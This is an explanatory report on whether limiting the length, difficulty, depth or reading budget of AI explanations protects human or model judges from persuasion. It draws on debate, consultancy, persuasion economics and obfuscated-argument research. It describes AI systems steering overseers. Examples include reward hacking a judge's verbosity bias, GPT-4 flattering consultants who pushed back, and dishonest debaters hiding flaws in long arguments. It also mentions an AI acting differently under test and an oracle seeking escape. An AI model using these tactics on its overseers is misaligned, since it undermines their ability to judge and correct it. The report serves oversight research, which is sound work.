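# Limiting the length and complexity of AI explanations as a guard against persuasion

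## What is being limited, and why

People who use AI systems, and the companies that train them, often ask a system to explain its answers and then use the explanation to decide whether to accept them. One proposed safeguard is to set a limit beforehand on the explanation's length, reading difficulty, or number of reasoning steps. The hope is that this gives the AI less room to mislead, though it also restricts how much useful information the AI can give.

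### The overseer's problem

In this report, a judge is a person or model that must reach a verdict from what an AI says. An overseer is a judge whose verdict governs how developers train or use the AI. Judging is harder when the AI knows more than the judge. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) compares such AIs to experts who have access to the truth but may not report it, and whose supervisor cannot tell a true answer from one that only seems true. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes the same difficulty in training, where the available supervisor may be less capable than the AI it supervises.

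Asking a model to explain its answer may help a judge assess it, since many people can follow a solution they could never have found. But *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) points out that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful, meaning that it need not describe how the model arrived at its answer. The judge therefore has to check the content of the explanation, which comes from the same model whose answer is in doubt.

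An explanation therefore has two effects. Informativeness is how much it improves the judge's accuracy when the speaker argues for the truth. Steering is moving the judge's verdict toward what the speaker wants, whether or not it is true. "Wants" is used loosely, because nobody has to intend the effect. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) defines AI persuasion as a process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs. It gives the case of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who came to believe that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, though Google had never meant it to suggest this. An explanation can also have one effect without the other. In a user study reported in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), some common kinds of explanation made people accept more of the AI's answers, both right and wrong.

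Questioning an AI harder may only prompt more persuasion. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, reports on 72 management consultants who used GPT-4, now an old model, to choose which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in. The researchers analyzed 4,339 logged prompts and found that when the consultants pushed back, GPT-4 first gave a large number of statistics supporting its original recommendation, then apologized and flattered them, then used a widening range of rhetoric. A word limit would have reduced the number of statistics, but it might not have left the consultants less swayed.

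### Debate, consultancy and judges that are models

The idea of short statements as a protection goes back to *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposed a training procedure called debate. Two AIs receive a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge then picks the side that gave the most true and useful information. One side's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The procedure depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which may or may not hold in a given setting.

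Irving and colleagues think short debates can settle large questions because a debate follows a single branch of the argument. In their example, one AI proposes a holiday in Alaska and the other proposes Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Neither discusses beaches or average temperatures, because neither expects them to decide the debate.

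They also argue for brevity on safety grounds. A sufficiently strong and badly aligned AI might talk a person into something dangerous through text alone, but they think one short sentence is unlikely to do it. If each statement is short, the AI needs many of them, and the opposing AI can win by pointing out the manipulation. Without an opposing AI, a length limit may still make manipulation take more messages, but nobody is there to object between them.

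In consultancy, a single AI (or a human expert standing in for it) argues for an assigned answer, and the judge may question it. In many setups, the assigned answer is wrong half the time. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst-case version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method in which people's ratings of a model's outputs steer its training. If the raters cannot tell true from false, the method teaches the model to sound truthful. The experiments by Michael and colleagues capped length throughout. Each debater could write 750 characters a turn, of which 250 could be verbatim quotation from the source text, and the consultant got double so that the judge saw the same amount per round. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a variant called open consultancy, in which the AI picks its own side, so the share of true arguments depends on the AI.

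Human time is expensive, so researchers often use a language model as the judge. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) used weaker models to judge stronger ones across a range of tasks, as a stand-in for people who must one day judge systems smarter than themselves. Model judges have their own weaknesses, including verbosity bias, a tendency to favour the longer of two arguments regardless of quality.

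When a judge's verdicts serve as the score in training, a model can learn to exploit such weaknesses instead of doing the task well, which is known as reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. Without an opponent, the model's scores kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. Adding a second AI as a critic helped, but only after the team limited how many words the critic could use. In early runs, the critic had defeated almost every solution, good or bad, by writing long critiques that exploited the judge's verbosity bias. The team concedes that the limit also prevents the critic from giving detail that might have helped the judge.

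### Four kinds of limit

A length cap limits the words, characters or pages in one message or in a whole exchange. It is the easiest to enforce.

A reading-level cap limits how hard the text is to read, usually by a formula based on word and sentence length. A well-known one is the Flesch reading-ease score, which the Maine Legislature's *Minimum Policy Language Simplification Standards* set out for insurance policies:

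score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

A higher score means easier text. Florida requires insurance policies to score at least 45, or the equivalent on another approved test, according to the Florida Senate's *Readable language in insurance policies* (2023).

A depth cap limits the number of reasoning steps between what the judge already accepts and the conclusion. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a 2007 essay, now on the site Read the Sequences, that a clear argument has to start from what its audience already knows or accepts. LessWrong's *Inferential Distance* defines the term as the number of steps or concepts a person still needs in order to understand a point. This distance varies with the reader, so nobody can measure an explanation's depth from the text alone. The case for a cap rests partly on the fact that an argument can contain a fatal error that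 is very hard to locate, a problem *Debate update* reports from experiments with human debaters.

A reading budget limits how much of a text the judge must inspect, whatever the text's full length. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) measure the work of judging a debate by counting only the bits of the transcript that the judge looks up. Zhang and colleagues give a more everyday example, in which an organiser tests the claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts by checking a few speaker and room requirements against fixed records. If the organiser picks one of J requirements at random, a schedule with a conflict fails the check with probability at least 1/J. This guarantee is weak, since even checking ten of fifty requirements at random finds a lone conflict only one time in five. A small budget works much better when someone with an interest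 in finding the error tells the judge where to look.

These limits are easy to confuse, because the plainest explanations satisfy all of them at once. Suppose an AI tells a clinic to discard a batch of vaccine, and the judge already accepts that the fridge failed and that the clinic's storage rules are sound. Set the limits at 20 words, a reading-ease score of at least 45, two steps, and 12 words that the judge must read. The first wording below passes on every count. Each of the others meets one limit and breaks the remaining three. (The figures for the long report are made up; the rest come from counting.)

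| Wording | Words (at most 20) | Reading ease (at least 45) | Steps (at most 2) | Words the judge must read (at most 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The fridge failed last night. The vaccine got warm. Throw it out." | 12 | 111 | 2 | 12 |
| "Refrigerator failure caused temperature excursion, hence antigen denaturation, hence diminished immunogenicity, hence mandatory disposal." | **14** | −67 | 4 | 14 |
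| "The fridge failed last night. So the box got warm. So the stuff in each vial broke down. So the shot will not teach the body what to fight. So a child who gets it could still fall ill. So throw it out." | 43 | **111** | 5 | 43 |
| "Notwithstanding the considerable procurement expenditure associated with replacement, the documented refrigeration interruption necessitates immediate disposal of the entire consignment in accordance with applicable institutional pharmaceutical storage regulations." | 27 | −81 | **1** | 27 |
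| A 40-page technical report; a rival AI must name the one line it disputes, "Sensor two read 19 degrees at dawn" | 15,000 | 20 | 60 | **7** |

If length is the only limit, the AI can pack four inferences into fourteen words, as in the second wording, and a judge who does not know the vocabulary cannot check any of them. The limits also do not depend on whether the explanation is true. Changing "warm" to "cold" in the third wording would turn the explanation into nonsense but leave its score the same.

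### Reasons and manipulation

Ideally, a limit would block manipulation and let good reasons through. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines rational persuasion as offering relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It defines manipulation as exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) adds that rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands the listener's scrutiny, whereas manipulation bypasses the listener's capacity to reason. Steering covers both, because a judge who follows respectable-looking reasons to a false verdict has still reached the verdict the speaker wanted.

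There is little reason to think manipulation takes more words than giving reasons does, so a word limit may not separate the two. *The Ethics of Manipulation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists tactics such as guilt trips, peer pressure and emotional blackmail, several of which fit in a sentence. The guilt trip "After all I've done for you" is six words. A piece of evidence generally needs more, since the listener has to know what the figure is, where it came from and what to compare it with. A tight limit could easily cut the evidence before it cuts the manipulation.

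The amount of information can also sway people, as GPT-4's many statistics suggest. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, reports that models told to include more facts changed people's political attitudes more. A limit that reduces the number of facts would probably make an explanation less persuasive, but if those facts are true, it would also remove information the judge needs.

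The two kinds of influence usually occur together. El-Sayed and colleagues call their distinction "hard to sustain in practice", giving the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and shames the client's body in the same conversation. If the coach had half the time, the client would hear less of each, but the coach would choose how much of each to cut. They also note that honest reasons can do harm when the listener lacks a relevant fact, as when someone is persuaded to give a child a nutritious meal without knowing about the child's allergy. A tight limit makes such gaps normal and gives a speaker who wants to mislead by omission an excuse for them.

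### When a cap improves the verdicts

If a cap weakens true and false arguments alike, its value depends on how often the AI argues for the truth. Suppose a judge must choose between two answers (the numbers here are invented). Without a cap, the judge is right 90% of the time when the AI argues for the truth and 35% of the time when it argues for a falsehood. With a cap, the figures are 75% and 60%. The cap lowers accuracy by 15 percentage points in the first case and raises it by 25 in the second.

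Let p be the share of cases in which the AI argues for the truth. The judge's overall accuracy is then

without the cap: 0.90p + 0.35(1 − p) = 0.35 + 0.55p

with the cap: 0.75p + 0.60(1 − p) = 0.60 + 0.15p

The cap raises accuracy only when p, the probability that the AI argues for the truth, is below 0.625 (0.25 > 0.40p). It raises accuracy from 62.5% to 67.5% at p = 0.5 but lowers it from 84.5% to 73.5% at p = 0.9.

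The value of p matters when interpreting experiments. Standard consultancy fixes p at one half, and Palod and colleagues did the same by showing each participant four right answers and four wrong ones. They had a good reason, because if the AI is nearly always right, people who accept everything seldom go wrong, and misplaced trust hardly shows up. But on the numbers above, an even split is on the side of the threshold that favors the cap, and Michael and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on human feedback may be right more than half the time. An experiment is far more useful if it reports the judge's accuracy separately for true and false arguments, because readers can then recalculate the results for a different p.

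The threshold also depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. The calculation counts both as equally bad. If accepting a falsehood is three times as bad as rejecting a truth, the same cap does more good than harm until p reaches about 83%.

Training may change p. Suppose the AI is rewarded for convincing the judge. Without the cap, a true case wins 90% of the time and a false case 65%, so arguing for the truth raises the AI's chance of winning by 25 percentage points. With the cap, a true case wins 75% of the time and a false case 40%, a difference of 35 points. An AI trained with the cap would therefore have a stronger incentive to argue for the truth, and if it responded to that incentive, p could rise so high that the cap no longer improved the verdicts. A developer might then reasonably keep the cap during training and drop it afterwards.

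## Models of persuasion when messages must be short

Whether a cap weakens false arguments more than true ones depends on what the AI can prove and on how the judge reasons. Economists and computer scientists have built mathematical models in which they state such assumptions explicitly and derive the judge's errors from them. Their conclusions about caps differ, mostly because they make different assumptions about the speaker.

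### Counting bits

The simplest argument for a length cap is based on counting. A bit is one yes-or-no choice, so there are at most 2^k different messages of k bits. If the judge always reacts the same way to the same message, the AI can cause at most 2^k different reactions, however clever it is. With five bits, that is at most 32 reactions, and someone could check them all beforehand for disastrous ones.

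In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose limiting the answers available to an oracle, an AI that can affect the world only by answering questions. They assume a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, aims to escape its confinement, and could give at least one answer that would lead to its release. Their "low-bandwidth" oracle has to choose from a list of permitted answers, which in the extreme case are just yes and no. For more open questions, they suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and permitting only shorter messages.

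An oracle that maximizes its long-run reward could evade a limit on each answer by spreading a dangerous message over several harmless ones. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require a reward that depends only on the next answer. The same problem can arise with separate oracles. Suppose the designers trust any message of up to 5 bits, but their question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs a 10-bit reply. They might ask one oracle for the first half and another for the second. If nobody can check the first half until the second arrives, the two can combine into a dangerous message even though every 5-bit message is safe. Designers can avoid this by asking questions that split into small parts and verifying each part before asking for the next.

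The counting argument also soon fails as messages get longer. Twelve words from a vocabulary of 1,000 can form 10^36 sequences, or about 120 bits. Most are gibberish, but the rest are still too many to inspect. Practical limits, such as the 750 characters per turn that Michael and colleagues allowed, permit far too many messages to list. At that length, the guarantee depends on knowing how short a dangerous message can be, and there is no established way to find out.

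A more basic difficulty is that an overseer's verdict is often just a yes or a no. If an AI reviews a piece of software and the danger lies in approving it, the dangerous message is "approve", which is only one bit long. A short answer can also make itself true. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that an oracle with a lot of freedom in its phrasing may choose wording that becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy. A length cap reduces that freedom, but Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that an oracle that only names a stock may cause investors to bid up its price.

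Their other design changes how the oracle is rewarded instead of limiting the length of its answers. In a small, random share of cases, nobody reads the answer, and an automatic system later scores it against what happened. The oracle earns reward only in those cases, so it gains nothing by influencing its readers. The design works only for questions that an automatic system can score.

### The prosecutor's one bit

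*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives a clear example of how much a one-bit message can sway a decision. A prosecutor wants convictions regardless of guilt. The judge wants correct verdicts, and both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. Without further evidence, the judge acquits everyone. The prosecutor chooses which tests to order and whom to question, but the judge knows these choices, and the law requires the prosecutor to report the result honestly.

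The best design for the prosecutor has two possible results, "guilty" and "innocent". Every guilty defendant gets the result "guilty", and so do three in seven of the innocent ones. For 100 defendants, that gives:

| | Result "guilty" | Result "innocent" |
|---|---|---|
| 30 guilty defendants | 30 | 0 |
| 70 innocent defendants | 30 | 40 |

A judge who sees "guilty" thinks the defendant is as likely to be guilty as innocent. That is just enough to convict, since Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that an indifferent judge does what the prosecutor prefers. The judge convicts 60 of 100 defendants while knowing that only 30 of the 100 are guilty.

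A longer report could not raise this number, because the judge convicts only when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. At most 30 innocent people can therefore be convicted alongside the 30 guilty ones, for a total of 60. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove more generally that whatever a speaker can achieve with an elaborate signal, it can also achieve by recommending an action. When the verdict is yes or no, the speaker needs only one bit, so a length cap does not limit how far it can steer the judge.

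The judge gets 70 of the 100 verdicts right, the same number as if the judge had acquitted everyone without hearing any evidence. An honest investigation would have led to 100 correct verdicts, and its result would also have been one bit long. So the judge cannot infer from the limit on length whether the report is useful.

A stricter standard of proof works better. If 30 of 100 defendants are guilty and the judge convicts only when at least 90% sure, the prosecutor can win at most 30 ÷ 0.9, or about 33, convictions. To win that many, he must design an investigation that clears nearly all the innocent, so about 97 of the 100 verdicts are correct. In general, if a share p of cases deserve a yes and the judge demands confidence t, with t above p, the speaker can win a yes in at most p/t of all cases. An overseer can raise t without shortening the AI's explanations, but this helps only if the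 AI, or whoever trains it, expects the overseer to stick to the higher standard.

This result depends on commitment, meaning that the prosecutor chooses the investigation publicly and cannot alter its findings afterwards. If he could report anything he liked, he would always say "guilty", and a rational judge would ignore him and convict nobody. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a speaker without this commitment cannot gain more than one with it, so 60% is an upper limit.

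The commitment need not be perfect. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* considers an official report that the speaker can sometimes replace with its own message, without the receiver knowing when. The prosecutor can still win convictions 60% of the time if he can replace the report at most three times in seven, because he can make the official investigation more accurate to compensate. If he can replace it more often, the judge stops believing any report of guilt.

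A trained AI fits the assumption in part. Its weights stay fixed after release, so an overseer can run it on many cases with known answers and measure how often it is right when it says "this is safe". The overseer is then in roughly the judge's position, unless the AI behaves differently when it recognises a test. In that case, the measured error rate describes only its behaviour under test. The persuasion model also assumes that the judge does the arithmetic perfectly, so it leaves out any benefit of a short text to a tired or hurried reader.

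### Verdicts with more than two options

Limits on the number of messages can matter when the judge has several options. In *Persuasion with Coarse Communication*, Aybas and Turkel (2019) keep Kamenica and Gentzkow's assumptions but allow the speaker only k different messages. They have in mind cases like a loan officer who can investigate a borrower as thoroughly as she likes but must report the result as one of the bank's fixed grades. The speaker never needs more messages than the number of available actions or the number of possible states of the world, whichever is smaller. A cap below that number can leave the speaker worse off.

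An example built on their results shows how much it harms the judge. One of three pumps has failed, each equally likely, and an AI supplied by the pump maker knows which. The operator replaces a pump if at least 60% sure that it has failed and otherwise calls an independent engineer. The maker profits from any replacement, needed or not. With three labels, A, B and C, the AI can do no better for the maker than name the failed pump, and the operator then always replaces the right one.

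If the cap now allows only the labels A and B, the AI can name A or B correctly when either has failed and toss a coin between them when C has failed. An operator who hears "A" should be two-thirds sure that A has failed, which is above the 60% bar. The cap has removed information, so a third of the replacements are now wrong, but it has not reduced the AI's influence, because the maker still sells a pump every time.

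If the operator demands 70% certainty, the same cap does reduce the maker's sales. Two-thirds certainty is no longer enough, so the AI can make only one of its two labels persuasive, and sales fall from 100% to about 48%. But the operator also replaces the right pump in only 33% of cases, down from 100%, and so would have been better off with the three labels.

Aybas and Turkel also prove a limit on how much one more message can help the speaker. Measured from the speaker's worst outcome, the payoff rises by at most a fraction 2/(k − 1) when the number of messages goes from k to k + 1. A third message can therefore at most triple the payoff, while an eleventh adds at most 22% and a thirty-third at most 6.5%. Removing one message is likely to reduce the speaker's payoff substantially only when very few are allowed.

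*Persuasion with Limited Communication* (2016) adds that a limit greatly reduces what the speaker can gain in some games, and that finding even a roughly optimal set of limited messages is NP-hard, so probably no efficient method works in every case. In principle, a cap could defeat a speaker by making the messages too hard to plan. But the hardness result concerns the worst cases, and some problems are easy, such as the prosecutor's, which can be solved with one line of arithmetic.

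Credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis suggest that people do stretch coarse labels in this way. Aybas and Turkel cite work by Griffin and Tang on 916 collateralized debt obligations, which are bundles of debt that banks sell in slices. Among those issued before April 2007, only 1.3% of AAA-rated slices met the agency's published default standard for AAA, and 92.5% met only the standard for the grade below. The label was short and familiar, but buyers could not tell from it that most of these slices fell short of the AAA standard.

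This model fits an AI that must choose from a fixed set of answers, such as risk grades from one to five. It fits a word limit less well, because even a short sentence can distinguish more cases than most judges have actions to choose from.

### Silence when there is room to speak

So far the judge has had to rely on knowing how the speaker produces its reports. But often a judge can check the facts directly, as with a quotation or a test log. The speaker can then withhold facts but cannot invent them, and the judge can draw conclusions from what is missing.

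Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, showed that when sellers can prove quality for free, all but the worst will do so. Suppose goods have a quality from 1 to 10, all equally common, and any seller can get a free certificate that proves it. If buyers assume that uncertified goods are average, at 5.5, every seller with a 6 or better will show a certificate. Buyers then know that the remaining goods are 5 or below and average 3, so sellers with a 4 or a 5 show certificates too. The average drops to 2, so the 3s follow, and then the 2s. In the end, buyers know that any good without a certificate is a 1.

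Economists call this unravelling. It is attractive for oversight because the judge only has to assume the worst about anything missing. Real sellers withhold more than the theory predicts, which is unsurprising given its conditions. The judge must know which facts the speaker has, and an overseer often doesn't know this about an AI. The judge must also be able to verify and understand those facts, and know that disclosing them is no burden to the speaker. Finally, the message must have room for all of them, and a cap on length may not leave enough.

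In a simple example, an AI wants an overseer to approve some software. The software has undergone ten independent tests, each with an even chance of passing, and deserves approval if it passed at least six. The AI can withhold results but cannot fake them. Without a cap on how many results the AI can show, the overseer counts every missing result as a failure, the AI shows every pass, and the overseer's decision is always right.

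If the AI can show only three test results, it shows three passes whenever it has at least three, which is about 95% of the time. Software that passed three tests then looks the same as software that passed all ten. The overseer can no longer treat the seven missing results as evidence of failures, because the rules did not allow the AI to show them.

An overseer who forgets that the AI picked the results will think the chance that the software deserves approval is 77%. It is really 40%, barely above the 38% from before the AI showed anything. An overseer who allows for the selection therefore rejects everything, and one who does not approves nearly everything. The share of correct verdicts depends heavily on who chooses the three results:

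| Arrangement | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| No cap; overseer counts missing results as failures | 100% |
| No results; overseer always rejects | 62% |
| AI picks any three; overseer takes them as typical | 43% |
| AI picks any three; overseer allows for the selection | 62% |
| Overseer picks three at random | 69% |
| AI must show three passes from the first five tests | 75% |

An unsuspecting overseer is worse off with the capped explanation than with no explanation. Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani, in *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure*, also find that wariness matters when senders choose what to show an audience with limited attention. Privacy rules that restrict what senders can learn about their audience help when, among other conditions, receivers are unwary.

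### Taking away the choice of facts

The last two rows of the table have the same cap as the two above them but give the AI less choice. Fishman and Hagerty (1990), in *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure*, study a speaker who can verifiably disclose some but not all of its information. They show that under certain circumstances, rules that limit the speaker's discretion make its disclosures more informative and lead to better decisions.

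In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) describe one version of the model. The truth is equally likely to be High or Low, and the speaker wants the listener to believe High. The speaker has several signals, all equally likely to be correct, and can show only one. The best rule fixes the order of the signals beforehand. If the speaker shows the fourth, the listener concludes that the first three all pointed to Low.

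Suppose each of ten signals is right 70% of the time. If the speaker may show any signal, it almost always has one that points to High, even when the truth is Low, so seeing that signal raises the listener's belief in High from 50% to only 51%. Under the fixed order, a favourable first signal raises the belief to 70%. If the speaker shows the second signal instead, the listener infers that the first was unfavourable, which cancels out the second and leaves the belief at 50%. If the speaker shows the third, the belief falls to 30%. The listener sees one signal either way, but under the fixed order, the speaker's choice also reveals something about the others.

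This depends on the judge being able to list the relevant facts before the AI speaks. That is realistic for a standard set of tests or a safety checklist, but much less so for an open-ended argument, where the judge may be relying on the AI to say which considerations matter. Even a complete list helps only if the judge understands it. In a later model, Fishman and Hagerty (2003) show that when too few customers would understand a disclosure, a firm may not make it voluntarily, and that a rule requiring disclosure then benefits at least some customers. This is a problem for caps, because the facts that most need a disclosure rule are the difficult ones, and those generally take the most space to explain.

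### Rules of argument for a busy listener

Glazer and Rubinstein's own model has five facts, each of which favours one of two sides. The listener wants to choose the side that most of the facts favour, and gives equal weight to all 32 possible combinations. Speakers can prove facts in their own favour and cannot lie, but there is time for only two facts in total. For each way of arranging the argument, one can count the combinations that lead to the wrong verdict:

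| Rule | Wrong verdicts out of 32 |
|---|---|
| One speaker wins by showing any two facts | 10 |
| Each side shows one fact at the same time (best rule) | 5 |
| One speaker wins by showing two facts from the group 1, 2, 3 or two from the group 4, 5 | 4 |
| One side shows a fact and the other replies with one (best rule) | 3 |

Under the grouping rule, a deserving speaker with three favourable facts out of five always wins, because at least two of those facts must be in the same group. A speaker with only two favourable facts wins in four of the ten possible cases, when both facts are in one group. Without the groups, such a speaker wins in all ten. The rule therefore removes 60% of the errors, while the listener still hears two facts.

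Adding an opponent improves on this only if the listener judges the replies in a particular way. Under the best rule, only certain replies count against a given fact. For example, fact 2 defeats fact 1, and fact 4 defeats fact 3. An opponent who answers with something else in effect admits to lacking the expected reply. Glazer and Rubinstein think people already argue a little like this. They asked 38 students to counter evidence that education had got worse in Bangkok, using equally good evidence about one of four other capitals. Half chose Manila, the nearest, although distance was irrelevant to the question.

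But the best rule is an arbitrary table that a listener would have to memorise. The best debate rule that uses only a natural distinction, such as "Far East" and "not Far East", leads to seven errors, compared with four for a single speaker under the grouping rule. So under a tight cap, two opposing AIs are not necessarily better than one AI under a well-chosen restriction.

Errors disappear if speakers may make claims without proving them. One side names three facts that it says are in its favour, and the other side wins if it can show that one of them is not. The listener hears three claims, checks at most one, and always reaches the right verdict, provided the opponent knows the facts and wants to win. This is a small-scale example of a reading budget, and computer scientists have proved related results about debates over arguments too long for any judge to read.

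All these rules assume that nobody can forge a fact. That assumption is reasonable for quotations from a text the judge can search, or for logs produced by the overseer's own systems. It is less reasonable for an AI's description of its own reasoning, because the overseer usually cannot check whether the description is true.

### Checking one claim out of two

In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) drop the ban on lying. The speaker can say anything, but the listener can check only one of two facts. In one of their examples, a job applicant describes his performance in two previous jobs, and the employer has time to interview only one of the former employers.

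Suppose each performance is a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and the employer wants to hire if the two add up to at least 1. If the employer always checks the first job and hires when that score is at least 1/2, a quarter of the decisions are wrong. Letting the applicant choose which job to check does not help if the threshold stays at 1/2, because weak applicants will point to their better score. Raising the threshold to 2/3 reduces the error rate to one in six.

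The one-in-six chance of a mistake comes from three kinds of mistake, each with probability 1/18. The employer hires some applicants whose first score is above 2/3 but whose second is too low, hires others whose second score is above 2/3 but whose first is too low, and rejects some whose scores are both below 2/3 but together good enough. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no other rule does better. An employer who lets the speaker choose the evidence must therefore ask for stronger evidence than one who chooses it.

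In other cases it is better to check at random. Suppose a lawyer claims that two witnesses contradict each other, and the judge can question only one of them. One testimony alone cannot show a contradiction. But if the lawyer must first state what both witnesses will say, and the judge then tosses a coin to decide whom to question, the judge catches a false claim half the time. With ten equally likely versions of each testimony, this rule gives the wrong verdict in 5% of cases on average, compared with 9% for the best rule without a coin toss.

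With two facts and one check, the best rule has an error rate of at most one in three, whatever the odds. If few requests should be accepted, the listener can reject them all, and if many should be, random checks catch half of the false claims. The listener also has no reason to abandon the best rule after hearing the speaker, so the rule works even if the listener cannot commit to it in advance.

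The coin toss works only because the lawyer has to describe both testimonies before learning which one the judge will check. If a length limit left room for only one testimony, he could describe whichever suited him. This is a reason to let an AI set out its whole case and to limit how much of it the overseer checks. The overseer must still be able to check the selected claims correctly, and an AI that knows more than its overseer can make claims that the overseer has no way to check.

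## Proofs about arguments too long for a judge to read

The employer and the judge in Glazer and Rubinstein's examples had two facts to consider and time to check one. An AI's argument may have thousands of steps. If the conclusion needs every step to be true, one false step invalidates the argument, but a judge who checks 20 steps at random out of 1,000 has only a 2% chance of finding it. For a 95% chance, the judge would have to check 950. If the argument had only 20 steps, the judge could check them all.

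Capping an argument's depth at 20 steps rules out every true conclusion that takes more than 20 steps to establish. Computer scientists have therefore looked for ways to let a judge trust a long argument after reading very little of it, usually with the help of an opposing AI. They have proved that this is possible, but most of the proofs depend on what the opposing AI can find.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can locate

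An opponent who knows which step of an argument is false can point the judge to it. But in 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported that in experiments with human debaters, the opponent often could not tell which step was false. A dishonest debater can make an obfuscated argument, which is a long argument that reaches a false conclusion through a flaw neither side can locate.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. A fast test shows that the number is not prime without revealing its factors, and no one knows an efficient way to find them. Suppose a dishonest debater says the number is prime, divides all the possible factors into 1,000 ranges, and claims for each range that it contains no factor. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that at most two of these claims are false. The honest debater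 knows that at least one is false but not which. In the words of *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the opponent of such an argument "can do no better than random guessing". Whichever range the honest debater picks, the dishonest one can divide it into smaller ranges and make the same claim about each.

The dishonest debater can make the same complaint. The honest side needs an argument of its own to prove that the fast test works, and the dishonest side can reply that some step in it must be wrong. The judge then has two complicated arguments, and each debater insists that the other's contains a mistake somewhere. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument will be correct, but so will almost every step in the dishonest one.

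Barnes and Christiano did not expect the RSA-2048 example to fool anyone, because the two arguments look so different. The honest debater could explain that a mistake in the proof should be much easier to find than a factor of a huge number. Physics problems worried them more, because they had constructed obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, including ones about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string, and saw no easy way to find the flaws except by looking at every step.

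A debater can use a simple method from formal logic to build an argument for a false claim F that is too long for a judge to read. The debater picks some claim A that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Logicians count "if A, then F" as false only when A is true and F is false, so exactly one of the two assertions is false. Anyone who is unsure about A can't tell which. The debater can then defend each assertion with two more in a similar way, which gives four assertions, still with only one false. After ten rounds there are 1,024, and a judge who checks 20 of them has a 2% chance of finding the false one.

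The original debate proposal by Irving and colleagues treated an opponent's failure to refute an argument as reliable evidence for it. Michael and colleagues note that in the worst case this failure is not reliable evidence, and judges can decide a debate only when one side has positively proved its case.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would find its flaws. This could be true because the argument is short, or because its conclusion fails only when many steps are false. For example, if an argument has 1,000 steps and its conclusion fails only when at least 100 are false, checking 20 steps at random would expose a false step in a failed argument at least 88% of the time. Debate might still let people verify arguments too large for them to understand unaided, but the arguments may have to be small relative to the computation used in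 training.

They thought that many important decisions have no justification of this kind. Experts often rely on concepts they have built up through experience, and an explanation that avoids those concepts may be enormously long. An expert can have good reason to be 90% confident in a claim but be unable to write, in a reasonable time, an argument that would make a layperson equally confident. A strict depth cap would exclude much of this knowledge, and if Barnes and Christiano are right, debate would not fully recover it.

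### Reading 23 bits of a million

Brown-Cohen and colleagues reached a much more hopeful result in February 2026. They found that the minimum number of bits a judge must read to decide a debate correctly can be tiny, even for very large computations. They call this number debate query complexity.

Their main tool is cross-examination, in which one debater writes out a whole computation and the other points to a single alleged error. They represent the computation as a circuit of simple gates, each of which turns two bits into one. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. The debate then goes as follows:

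1. Alice, an AI defending an answer, writes down the output of every gate.
2. Bob, the opposing AI, either accepts this or names one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs.
3. The judge reads the number of that gate, Alice's value for it, and her values for its two inputs.
4. If the output breaks the rule for that gate, Bob wins. If it doesn't, Alice wins.

If Alice's final answer is false, she must have got at least one gate wrong, so Bob has something to point to. If she did everything correctly, any gate he names will pass. It takes log₂(s) bits to name one gate out of s, and the judge reads three values besides:

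bits read ≤ log₂(number of gates) + 3

For a computation with 2^20 (about a million) gates, the judge reads 20 + 3 = 23 bits. Doubling the number of gates adds only one bit. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input, any judge who always decides correctly must read about 20 bits, so 23 is close to the minimum. Choosing the bits at random barely lowers that minimum.

This formula does not include the depth of the computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also analyze a debate in which the two sides trace their dispute from the answer back to the inputs, one gate at a time, while the judge reads every move. The judge in that debate reads at most one bit more than the number of levels. If the million gates formed 1,000 levels, the judge might read 1,001 bits, compared with 23 under cross-examination. So an overseer with a suitable opponent for the AI can limit how much the judge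 reads without limiting the depth of the computation.

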